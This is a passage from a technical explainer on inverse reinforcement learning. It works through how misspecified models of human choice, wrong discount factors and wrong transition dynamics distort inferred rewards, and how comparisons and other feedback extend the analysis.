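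Hong and colleagues consider this scenario unlikely in practice, with good reason. The person's bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data. Although the density is highest at those actions, the person would hardly ever act within such a narrow window, so the learner would hardly ever see the misleading data. As part of its case against assuming a fixed model of behaviour, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a result of this kind, in which arbitrarily small errors in the model cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward parameters. The paper is right that this can happen, but it usually won't.

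### A bound on the error

The positive theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that a unique set of parameters fits the data best under the true process g, and that these are the true parameters. This excludes ambiguity and sampling error. With a perfect model, the bound gives an error of zero for any amount of data, which could not be true if it counted chance variation in the sample as error.

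The second assumption is strong log-concavity. Take any action in any state and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameters. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c > 0. It therefore has at most one peak, and the peak cannot be flat. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error satisfies

E ‖θ_h − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[ D(g ‖ f) ]

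The right-hand side averages the divergence over the states the person visits, using only the true reward. It isn't affected by how badly the model would predict people with other rewards.

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the θ_h that minimises the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. Strong log-concavity means that this divergence rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from θ_h, so at the true parameters θ\* it is at least (c/2)‖θ_h − θ\*‖². Rearranging gives the bound.

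Suppose a person chooses between two actions, the first worth θ and the second worth 0. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. If θ\* is 0.85, the model predicts that the person takes the first action 70% of the time. If the person actually takes it 80% of the time, the learner infers that θ is 1.39, a squared error of 0.29. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the first action. If θ can range from −2 to 2, the curvature is never below 0.105, and the bound on the squared error is 0.49.

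The factor 2/c depends heavily on the range of θ. If θ can be anything from −5 to 5, the factor rises from 19 to about 300, and if θ has no limit, no positive c exists. The problem, as before, is very strong preferences. When someone almost always makes the same choice, tiny differences in behaviour correspond to large differences in reward.

Hong and colleagues also give a case in which log-concavity fails for a different reason. On a grid of nine cells, a person in the centre is drawn upward with strength max(θ, 10 − θ). Going up is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as θ increases, but a log-concave function cannot rise after it has fallen. A learner that sees only this choice cannot tell θ = 2 from θ = 8. The problem arises even though the person is rational and ordinary, because going up can be worthwhile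 for two different reasons, which is common when people plan ahead.

The assumption also fails whenever some change in the parameters doesn't affect behaviour, because the curve is flat in that direction. Potential shaping is such a change when every entry of the reward function is a separate parameter, so the theorem can't apply to the unrestricted reward functions that Skalse and Abate study.

### Testing the bound

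Hong and colleagues tested whether the error behaves as the bound predicts, but did not prove that realistic biases satisfy log-concavity. They began with three simulated grids of 8 by 4 cells. A person crosses the grid to reach a goal worth 3, avoiding lava on the way, or settles for a "waypoint" worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner is given everything except the value of the goal, which it estimates by searching 64 values from 1 to 4. The researchers calculated the person's behaviour exactly, so there was no sampling error.

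In one set of tests, the simulated person underestimated how often moves go astray and took the dangerous route to the goal too readily. In the other, the person discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint too readily. The learner assumed neither bias. In all three grids, small divergences between the model and the person's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same misjudgement of the odds caused larger errors in one grid than in the others, but it also caused larger divergences there. The model's error in predicting behaviour therefore seems a better warning sign than the size of the person's misjudgement.

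These experiments are more informative than the corresponding theory. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ_f − γ_g| / ( (1 − γ_f)(1 − γ_g) )

where γ_f is the discount factor the learner assumes, γ_g is the person's own, |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A similar bound covers false beliefs about where actions lead. In the grids, there are five actions and the largest reward is 4. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is 0.97, the formula gives about 670, which must still be multiplied by 2/c. But the learner only considers values from 1 to 4, so its squared error can never exceed 9.

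The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner watched the player steer and had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in. Each dataset contained 10,000 observations, and each test used ten datasets. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others were still learning the game. The results resembled those from the grids, including the results for the players still learning, whose mistakes do not fit the theory of biased planning.

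Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they played almost perfectly could misjudge where they were heading. The researchers improved the learner's model by gradually mixing in more of the imitation policy, and the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

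This last result is weaker than it looks because each improved model blends the old model with the correct one, so the improvements are bound to end at the correct model. A psychologist's improved model might be just as close to the human policy by KL divergence but differ from it in a more harmful direction. All the experiments also infer a single number from a narrow range, which leaves little room for the errors that worry Skalse and Abate. Chan and colleagues (2021) likewise found that better models of the person reduce the error in experiments with various simulated biases.

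### Why the two answers differ

The two papers measure the error in the reward differently. Suppose the person who values two actions at 0.01 and 0 has a slight habit that reverses how often they choose each, so the learner infers −0.01 and 0. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared error is 0.0004, but the STARC distance is as large as it can be. The STARC distance compares the loss with everything the person stands to gain or lose, and this person loses all of it, although it amounts to only 0.01.

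Behaviour can look like indifference even when the stakes are high. Suppose someone with poor eyesight chooses between two medicine bottles with labels they can barely read. The right medicine is worth 1 to them and the wrong one 0, but their β is only 0.01, so they too choose correctly 50.25% of the time. A slight habit of reaching for the bottle on the left could reverse the percentages. Even a learner given the correct β would then infer a value of −1 for the right medicine, a squared error of 4. The theorem of Hong and colleagues allows an error this large because the curvature c for so noisy a person is only 0.000025. The factor 2/c is therefore 80,000, and multiplying it by the divergence of 0.00005 gives a bound of about 4.

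The two analyses agree that a small error in the model can do great harm when a person has a strong preference but their behaviour carries little information about it. They disagree about a person who behaves identically but is nearly indifferent. A learner can only tell these two people apart if it knows from some other source how noisy their choices are.

The distance between parameters can also be too strict a measure. If a person has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner will infer rewards of (4, 0) when the true rewards are (2, 0). The squared error is 4, the same as in the medicine example, but the learner still ranks every policy correctly.

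Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward is false in most real cases. For the noisy models, one can often address this objection by adopting a convention that makes the best fit unique. Rawat and Rust mention one such convention, from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), which requires some known policy to have an expected reward of zero in every state. Any reward function can be made to meet this requirement by using potential shaping to subtract that policy's value, which doesn't change how the reward function ranks policies in the same environment. The convention causes problems only if someone interprets the individual rewards as the person's motives or uses the reward function in a different environment.

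Their other objection, that the paper leaves strong log-concavity mostly unexamined, is harder to answer. Hong and colleagues show that their adversarial construction violates this condition and that a simple navigation problem can too, but they do not say how to check whether it holds for a real person. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could unknowingly make a catastrophically bad inference.

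The analyses also differ in which people they consider. Skalse and Abate require the learner to be right about every possible person, whereas Hong and colleagues' bound applies to one true reward and averages over datasets. Hong and colleagues point out a similar disagreement in research on Bayesian inference. Owhadi and colleagues (2015) showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, but Sprungk (2020) found that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

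### Restricting the possible rewards

One can object to any worst-case result that the worst case may never occur. If we know that people's rewards are simple, depend on only a few features, or are neither very weak nor very strong, we can exclude all other rewards and require robustness only for these.

Skalse and Abate say that, of their main negative results, only the one about small perturbations could be avoided by making assumptions about the true reward alone, because its proof relies on rewards close to zero. Their results about a wrong discount factor or transition function do not depend on the true reward being unusual.

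One can also replace a hard restriction with a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards people have. If the model is robust on a set of likely rewards, the earlier guarantee for restrictions that are only probably true applies to that set.

Choosing the set involves a trade-off. Suppose people choose between two actions with β = 1, and the difference in value between the actions is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we leave out people whose preference is weaker than some minimum, the following guarantees hold for the rest.

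| Minimum difference in value | People left out | Shift in behaviour that cannot reverse the inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | up to 0.25 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 8% | up to 2.5 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 38% | up to 12 percentage points |
| 1 | 68% | up to 23 percentage points |

If the model is never wrong by more than one percentage point, an assistant can pick the wrong action only for people whose two values differ by less than about 0.04, who make up 3% of the population. Each of them would lose less than 0.04 from the mistake. For this population, a nearly correct model gives nearly correct results on average, although the worst-case theorem still fully applies.

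The drawback is that the true reward has to lie in the chosen set. Someone who is indifferent takes each action half the time, and no reward with a minimum difference of 0.1 predicts that. A learner restricted to this set must either treat the person's behaviour as impossible or attribute to them a preference they don't have. The prior also has to be right about how strong people's preferences are relative to the noise in their choices, so the table would be far too optimistic for people who can barely read the labels.

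Another option is to restrict the mistakes instead of the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that some reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour perfectly, and that the same reward does so in every environment under consideration. The assumption covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. It also covers one who is more or less random than the learner thinks, since a wrong level of randomness amounts to a rescaled reward. The paper shows that the loss from such a mismatch grows at most with its square, so the bound for a mismatch of 20% is four times the bound for 10%. (A wrong level of randomness costs something here because the objective includes the bonus for acting randomly.)

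The assumption that a nearby reward explains the person's behaviour makes the analysis much easier, but it includes most of what one would like to prove. It means that g = f ∘ t for some t that changes the true reward only a little, which is the condition for robustness. A model can predict behaviour well without meeting this condition. The person with the medicine bottles departs from the model by half a percentage point, yet the only rewards that explain their behaviour favour the wrong bottle.

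## What if the discount rate or the environment is modelled wrongly?

Even a learner with the right decision rule must specify its parameters, including the discount factor γ and the transition function τ, which are both hard to know. Skalse and Abate cite a meta-analysis by Percoco and Nijkamp (2009) in which estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. Designers of artificial agents often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to find out later which value they used. The transition function can be wrong because the learner misjudges the world or because the person acted on false beliefs about it.

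In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that any error in either parameter can lead the learner to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. They presumed that a small error would at least lead to similar policies. In 2024 they proved that nothing guarantees this:

- If potential shaping does not affect a model's predictions, the model is not ε-robust to any error in γ, however small, for any ε below 0.5.
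- If S'-redistribution does not affect a model's predictions, the same holds for any error in τ.

Both results hold whether one computes the STARC distance with the learner's value of the parameter, the person's, or some third value.

The two theorems cover all three standard models and probably most others that will be proposed. Potential shaping should not change the behaviour predicted by any model with exponential discounting, and redistribution does not change the behaviour predicted by any model that derives it from the optimal values Q\*. The result about discounting also requires that, in at least one state, the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next state. Otherwise the person never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The result about dynamics requires only that τ is wrong for one action in one state.

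### A loan at the wrong interest rate

Suppose a person can go from a starting state to an end state either directly or through a middle state. Potential shaping can change any reward function by adding 900 to the step into the middle state and subtracting 1,000 from every step out of it. Someone who discounts at 0.90 values the loss one step later at 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, which cancels the gain, so their behaviour does not change. At 0.91 the discounted loss is 910, so the change makes the route through the middle state 10 worse.

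Suppose the person discounts at 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.90. Under the learner's model, the reward functions with and without the loan predict the same behaviour, so the learner may choose the one with the loan. That reward function undervalues the middle route by 10 at the person's own discount factor. Judging the result at 0.90 instead would not remove the problem, because the person's true reward might contain a loan of 910 against 1,000, which does not affect their behaviour at 0.91 but changes the ranking of policies at 0.90.

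The theorem doesn't limit the size of the loan. With a discount of 0.91, borrowing 90,000 against 100,000 makes the route 1,000 worse, and lending on the same terms makes it 1,000 better. If the sums are large enough, this difference outweighs everything else in the reward function. The borrower's and lender's rewards then rank policies in nearly opposite orders, and the STARC distance between them approaches 1. Since the same data fit both rewards, any reward the learner chooses must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them, by the argument that gave the 2ε limit earlier.

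Much smaller sums can change a decision. Suppose Alice, with two days left to write her paper, discounts at 0.91. Working at once is worth 2 to her, and waiting until tomorrow is worth 1.82. Subtracting 18 from the reward for waiting today and adding 20 to the reward for each of tomorrow's actions changes nothing at 0.90. At 0.91, however, waiting and then working is now worth −18 + 0.91 × 22 = 2.02, so an assistant with this reward function would advise her to wait. The amount added to tomorrow's rewards has to exceed 18 to change the advice. If the learner had assumed 0.909 instead of 0.90, that amount would have to exceed 180.

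### A bet at the wrong odds

A wrong transition function causes the same problem through redistribution. Suppose we model an action as equally likely to lead to either of two places. A reward of 100 for reaching the first and −100 for the second then averages 0, the same as no reward for either. If the real odds are 51 to 49, the average is 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2. A person with these rewards should therefore choose the action over a certain reward of 1, but a person who values both places at 0 should not.

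More generally, let the first place have probability p under one transition function and q under another. As long as p and q differ, one can find rewards r₁ and r₂ that satisfy

p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂ = m and q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂ = X

for any m and X. The rewards can therefore keep the average m that the observed behaviour requires at the first odds, while the average at the second odds takes any value at all. If the two transition functions differ for every action in every state, redistribution can produce any possible ranking of policies. A difference for a single action is enough to make one reward function favour policies that take this action as often as possible, and another favour policies that take it as rarely as possible.

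Allowing rewards to depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution, but potential shaping can do similar damage. Suppose we subtract 100 from the reward for every action in the first of the two places the bet can lead to, and add 100 to the reward for every action in the second. At even odds, this doesn't change the value of the bet. At 51 to 49 in favour of the first place, it lowers the value by 1.8 if γ is 0.9.

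Skalse and Abate also give an example that needs neither large rewards nor fine balance. A person on a grid whose opposite edges join up chooses to move up, down, left or right. If the floor is dry, they move in the direction they chose, but if it is slippery, they are equally likely to move in that direction or along either of the neighbouring diagonals. The following two reward functions have the effect that Skalse and Abate describe.

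| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery floor, choosing right earns an average of 1 under both reward functions, choosing left earns −1, and the other two choices earn 0, so no behaviour on that floor can distinguish the two functions. On the dry floor, diagonal moves never happen, so the first function favours going right and the second favours going left. Their STARC distance there is 1.

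False beliefs cause the same difficulty, even when the learner knows what the person believes. A person who is sure that a coin is fair will be indifferent between betting 100 on heads and not betting. If the coin actually lands heads 51% of the time, their behaviour does not show whether they would be better off betting.

### How much do the counterexamples prove?

One objection is that few people have reward functions in which large amounts almost exactly cancel. This objection has some force, because the distortion is the size of the error multiplied by the size of the loan or bet. If the loan cannot exceed 20, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor distorts its value by at most 0.2. Hong and colleagues also assume a limit on rewards in their bounds for people who are short-sighted and people who have false beliefs about where actions lead.

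Large and nearly balanced amounts are sometimes realistic, though. People take out loans, and they study or train hard now for later benefits. If the gains and losses from such a choice are large and nearly equal, a small error in the discount factor can reverse the sign of its total value.

The theorems also allow the learner to choose any reward function that fits, but a sensible learner would not add a loan without a reason. Suppose Alice is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and discounts at 0.91, while the learner assumes 0.90. Her behaviour on the first day shows that working is worth 0.18 more to her than waiting. If the learner assigns zero reward to every step that doesn't finish the paper, it infers that finishing tomorrow is worth 2 and finishing today 1.98. Finishing on either day is actually worth 2 to her, so the error is tiny.

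Planning with the same wrong γ or τ that was used to learn the reward can also help. The learner chooses a reward whose optimal values, computed with the wrong parameter, match the differences it observes. A Boltzmann-rational person takes their best action most often, so a machine that plans with the same wrong parameter will find the person's best policy, even if the learned reward contains a huge loan. The errors cancel completely as long as the machine acts in the same environment. But the machine then only recommends what the person already does most often, which counting their actions would also have shown. The STARC distance is stricter because it compares the true and learned rewards under a single discount factor and transition function.

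Skalse and Abate point out that the discounting result need not apply if the reward function rewards only a single step, meaning one action in one state with one result. Potential shaping changes the rewards of at least two steps, so it cannot turn one such reward function into another. They say that the discount factor then no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true if each action has only one possible result, since the person should reach the rewarded step as soon as possible, but it can be false if results depend on chance. Suppose one route reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.905 and otherwise never, while another always reaches it one step later. The first route is better if the discount factor is 0.90, but the second is better if it is 0.91.

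### Using a correct reward in a changed environment

Even when the learner's model of the person is perfect, the loan and the bet cause trouble if someone then uses the learned reward with a different discount factor or in a different environment. A learner that correctly assumes a discount factor of 0.90 may learn a reward with a loan of 900 against 1,000. An engineer who uses this reward with a discount factor of 0.91 will undervalue the middle route by 10. A reward learned on the slippery floor may send a robot in exactly the wrong direction once the floor is dry.

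Skalse and Abate proved that this problem affects every model covered by the two theorems. If τ changes, or if γ changes where actions matter, then for any behaviour the learner observes, some pairs of rewards that fit it have a STARC distance arbitrarily close to 1. Changing only the starting state does no harm, since rewards with the same optimal policies or the same policy order still agree.

This is awkward for IRL, since use in new environments is a main reason for learning a reward at all. A more encouraging result comes from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who limit the size of rewards. They assume a model of the maximal causal entropy kind and rewards that depend on the state and action. Suppose that the observed behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. In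 a new environment, a machine that optimises this reward (with the same bonus for randomness) then loses at most

(2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ }

Here D is the greatest L2 distance between any two rewards the learner considers, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The angle θ describes how much the two environments differ in which changes to the reward leave behaviour unchanged. It is small when the transition functions are similar.

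With perfect data, the bound on the loss therefore shrinks with the square of sin θ. But it also grows with the square of D, so it becomes useless if rewards can be arbitrarily large, as they can in Skalse and Abate's theorems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the absolute amount of reward lost, whereas the STARC distance reflects the loss as a share of what the person has at stake.

### Learning from several environments

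A change to the reward function that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment often does in another. Adding the loan of 900 against 1,000 does not alter the behaviour of someone who discounts at 0.90, but makes someone who discounts at 0.91 less likely to enter the middle state. A learner that observes both people and is told that they share a reward function can therefore detect the loan. This is why Cao and colleagues could use two sufficiently different situations to recover a reward function up to a constant, which is precise enough to give the right policy in any environment.

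In practice, the two situations have to differ enough for a learner with limited data to recover the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the person wants to be in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the person does, so their behaviour reveals nothing about which state they prefer. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. A learner with perfect knowledge of both policies could recover the reward, however slight the increase. But that action matters so little that the person's behaviour is also almost optimal for someone who wants to be in state 0. A learner with limited data may therefore infer that the person prefers state 0, and a machine that uses this inferred reward will do badly in a third environment where actions have more influence.

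Their general result replaces the yes-or-no condition of earlier work with an angle. If both people are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any environment whatsoever is at most

ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) )

where θ₂ is the second-smallest angle between the two environments' sets of changes that do not affect behaviour. (The smallest angle is always zero because adding a constant to every reward has no effect in either environment.) When θ₂ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

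The constants make this guarantee very weak. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the bound multiplies ε̂ by more than a trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and cover the worst case. The bound also gets worse as the weight of the entropy bonus falls, because people then make fewer of the mistakes that show how strong their preferences are.

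Their experiment supports the claim that the angle matters. They simulated two people crossing a windy grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and tested the learned reward in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions swapped. Stronger winds gave a larger angle between the two training environments. With between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each person, the learned reward was closer to the true one and worked better in both test environments when the angle was larger.

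If demonstrations are expensive but environments are easy to alter, the learner can choose which environments to see demonstrations in. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change an object's mass for much less than it pays a skilled operator to move the object. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a method for this case. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the weights have a known limit. The learner first goes through all the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly asks for demonstrations in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of.

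After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. But this guarantee starts only after the first phase, and the upper bound on the length of that phase grows with the number of environments. In the experiments, a much shorter first phase was enough, and the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward. In an environment outside the available set, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects, because the available environments may not reveal a part of the reward that matters there.

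All these methods require the learner to know γ and τ in each environment. Using several environments reduces ambiguity and can help expose a wrong parameter, but it does not correct one. With n states and k actions, noisy behaviour in two environments supplies 2n(k − 1) numbers, while a reward that depends on the state and action has only nk − 1 unknowns, apart from the constant. The data therefore contain at least one more number than the learner needs, and a learner with the wrong discount factor will often find that no single reward function fits both sets of behaviour. In a single environment, some reward function always fits, so the learner cannot detect the error this way.

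### Copying someone whose world works differently

An engineer may care less about the reward than about how well a machine performs with it. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that watches a demonstrator in one environment and has to act in another, such as a self-driving car that learns from a car with different handling. The learner does not know the demonstrator's transition function. Its algorithm, derived from the maximal causal entropy model, looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator does.

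Viano and colleagues compared this learner with one that receives demonstrations from its own environment. They proved that the difference in true reward between the two learners' policies is at most

( γ R_max / (1 − γ)² ) · d(τ_L, τ_E)

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and d is the largest difference, summed over next states, between the learner's and demonstrator's transition probabilities for any one action. Odds of 51 to 49 between two next states, instead of 50 to 50, give d = 0.02. If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, the difference in performance is then at most 1.8, while returns can range from −10 to 10. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 198, but no two policies can differ by more than 200. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so it cannot be improved in general.

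This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate, because it bounds the performance of a policy rather than the distance between rewards. The learner uses its reward only in the environment where it fitted that reward. All the rewards that fit there lead to the same policy, so it does not matter whether one of them contains a huge loan. Viano and colleagues also restrict rewards to depend only on the state. They argue that a reward for a particular action should not carry over to another environment, because how good the action is depends on where it leads.

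The learner must also be able to visit states as often as the demonstrator does, which may be impossible if, for example, its car cannot turn as sharply. Viano and colleagues give a condition for checking whether it can. They also propose an algorithm that prepares the learner for a mismatch by training it against an imaginary opponent who controls a fixed share of what happens. The learner looks for a policy that matches the demonstrator even when the opponent makes this as hard as possible. In their experiments, the algorithm performed more steadily than the standard one when the environments differed.

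### People who do not discount exponentially

So far, the person and the learner have both discounted exponentially, differing at most in γ. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away instead has weight 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the effect of this change with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the results afterwards has 30. The person can also go home at any point before exercising, for a reward of 0. With k = 1, rewards zero, one and two steps away have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

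Before the person joins, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically is therefore not enough to predict what they will do. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises as planned. A naive person buys it, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never buy it. All three have the same reward function and discounting, but a learner that assumes exponential discounting would have to infer different rewards for them. For example, it might infer that the naive person values the membership itself.

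Skalse and Abate built a noisy version of each type by putting that type's values into the Boltzmann formula. They proved that noisy naive or sophisticated behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping if every course of events ends within a fixed number of steps. They left open which type describes people best.

This ambiguity does no harm when predicting the same person in the same environment. But an assistant might be meant to help someone act in their long-term interest, and so discount their rewards exponentially with γ = 0.9. Under the original rewards, joining and exercising is then worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9. If we add 15 to the reward for buying the membership and subtract 30 from the reward for each action available at the gym, the two changes cancel under weights of 1 and 1/2, so all three types behave as before. With γ = 0.9, however, the changes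 lower the plan's value by 12, to −3.1, so the assistant cannot tell from the person's behaviour whether to recommend the gym.

The reply about huge, finely balanced rewards does not help here, because hyperbolic and exponential weights differ so much after one step that the added amounts are no larger than the rewards already in the example. Skalse and Abate proved that the problem arises for every reward function in almost any environment of this kind, unless the person's weight for the next step equals γ. Even if the two are equal, the problem arises in some environments because the weights differ at later steps.

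They did not study a learner that assumes the wrong kind of discounting. But by the earlier result, no wrong model is robust to a process whose behaviour leaves harmful ambiguity. So if the learner must find the best policy under exponential discounting, it cannot guarantee success with such a person, whichever model it assumes.

The standard itself is also open to question. Before joining the gym, the person wants to exercise, but once there they want to go home, so no single ranking of policies matches their preferences at both times. The STARC distance avoids this problem by assuming exponential discounting. An assistant that makes the same assumption has decided how much the person's later wishes should count, which the person's behaviour does not determine.

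## How does the analysis extend to comparisons and other kinds of feedback?

People also show what they want when they compare two outcomes, push a robot's arm aside or switch a machine off. The earlier results cover this feedback too, because their proofs do not require the data to be a policy. Skalse and Abate allow f to be any reward object, so given a reward function, it could return a table of probabilities for how a person compares options, a distribution over corrections, or the probability that the person presses an off switch. As before, f is robust to exactly the errors that amount to a harmless change in the reward (g = f ∘ t).

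### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general way to write down f. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, which may never be stated. A grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, or into a probability distribution over trajectories. The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, where G is the return of a trajectory:

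P(c | R, C) = exp(β E[G(ψ(c))]) / Σ_c' exp(β E[G(ψ(c'))])

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
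| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Staying put from now on, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or blame | Praise, blame | What the machine did (praise), or what the person expected of it (blame) |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any trajectory that obeys the instruction, all equally likely |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | Any past human behaviour that leads to that state |

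Suppose a machine is about to carry out a plan with a return of −3, while stopping has a return of 0. With β = 1, a person watching presses the off switch with probability 0.95. A learner can infer from this probability that the plan is worth 3 less than stopping.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people choose as randomly as possible while keeping their average return within a fixed amount of the best available. If the options are single actions valued by Q\*, the formula gives the Boltzmann-rational model from IRL.

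The grounding for praise and blame is based on experiments in which people judged a machine relative to their expectations. If a person expects a return of 5 and the machine earns 4, they blame it with probability 0.73. If they expect 1 and it earns 2, they praise it with the same probability. A learner that treats praise as a reward and blame as a punishment would conclude that a return of 2 is better than a return of 4.

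The formula can therefore be wrong about the grounding, β, the exponential form or the set of options, and these errors have very different effects.

### A recipe for new kinds of feedback

Skalse and Abate describe how to find the errors that any new learning method tolerates:

1. Write down f, the data that the method expects from a person with a given reward function.
2. Find the ambiguity of f, meaning which reward functions lead to the same data.
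3. Choose a standard of closeness, and check that the ambiguity respects it.
4. List all the changes to a reward function that the standard permits.
5. Compose f with each of these changes. The method tolerates the resulting processes and no others.

Comparisons of trajectories are a good test case. The usual model is named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂))))

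This is the logistic function of β times the difference in return, so the log-odds that the person prefers ξ₁ equal β times that difference.

### What comparisons reveal

The ambiguity depends on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if people compare trajectory fragments of every length, the learner can work out the reward for every possible step. For example, it can use comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. If people compare only complete trajectories from the starting states, potential shaping can go undetected, as long as Φ has the same value in every starting state. The rewards for steps that can never occur also remain unknown.

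Comparisons can therefore reveal differences in preferences that don't show up in behaviour. The two bus passengers, one of whom appears to like being late, make the same choices about whether to take the bus, but give opposite answers when asked to compare an on-time trip with a late one. A wrong transition function also does less harm, because the learner can calculate the return of a trajectory it has seen without predicting where actions lead.

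A wrong discount factor can still do harm if people compare only complete trajectories. The loan of 900 against 1,000 from the previous section does not change the return of any complete trajectory at a discount factor of 0.90, so a learner that assumes 0.90 cannot rule it out. If people also compare fragments, they can judge the step into the middle state by itself, so the learner can detect the loan.

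As with behaviour, much of the information in comparisons comes from noise in the person's choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. A person who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is only worth taking if the prize is more than 10, so these error-free comparisons cannot identify the best policy.

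Bradley-Terry noise would reveal the size of the prize, but only with a lot of data. With β = 1, a person chooses a loss of 10 over the safe outcome about once in 22,000 comparisons. Asking people to compare gambles instead of outcomes is more practical. Skalse and colleagues show that even noiseless comparisons of gambles determine the reward up to positive scaling and the changes that complete trajectories already leave undetermined.

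### Which errors comparisons tolerate

Suppose people compare complete trajectories and we want the learned reward to have the right policy order. The ambiguity respects this standard, so steps 4 and 5 apply. The permitted changes are positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and each corresponds to a harmless error in the model of the person:

- Positive scaling amounts to a wrong β, as it did for the Boltzmann-rational model, so a wrong β is harmless here too.
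- Potential shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of a trajectory that starts in s₀. A judge who is stricter about trajectories with an easy start therefore does no harm, because no policy can choose where it starts.
- S'-redistribution changes how much luck counts. A judge might give every bus trip a score of 3, the average value of taking the bus, whether or not the bus was late. The learner would be wrong about how much the person minds being late, but would still rank policies correctly in that environment.

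Combinations of these errors are harmless too. Any other error that still produces a Bradley-Terry table changes the policy order for at least one possible person.

The argument about β works for every kind of feedback in the table above, provided the feedback reveals enough to rank policies. It can fail when a learner combines several kinds. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate pieces of feedback, with a separate β for each. Suppose three trajectories are worth 2, 1 and 0. A person compares the first two carefully, with β = 2, and reveals their preference between the last two through hasty corrections, with β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers returns of 3, 1 and 0. It will then prefer a 45% chance of the best trajectory and a 55% chance of the worst to the certainty of the middle one, because it values these options at 1.35 and 1. Their true values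 are 0.9 and 1. An error in β would be harmless if the learner used only one of these kinds of feedback, but to combine them it needs the correct ratio between the two βs.

### When no reward function fits the data

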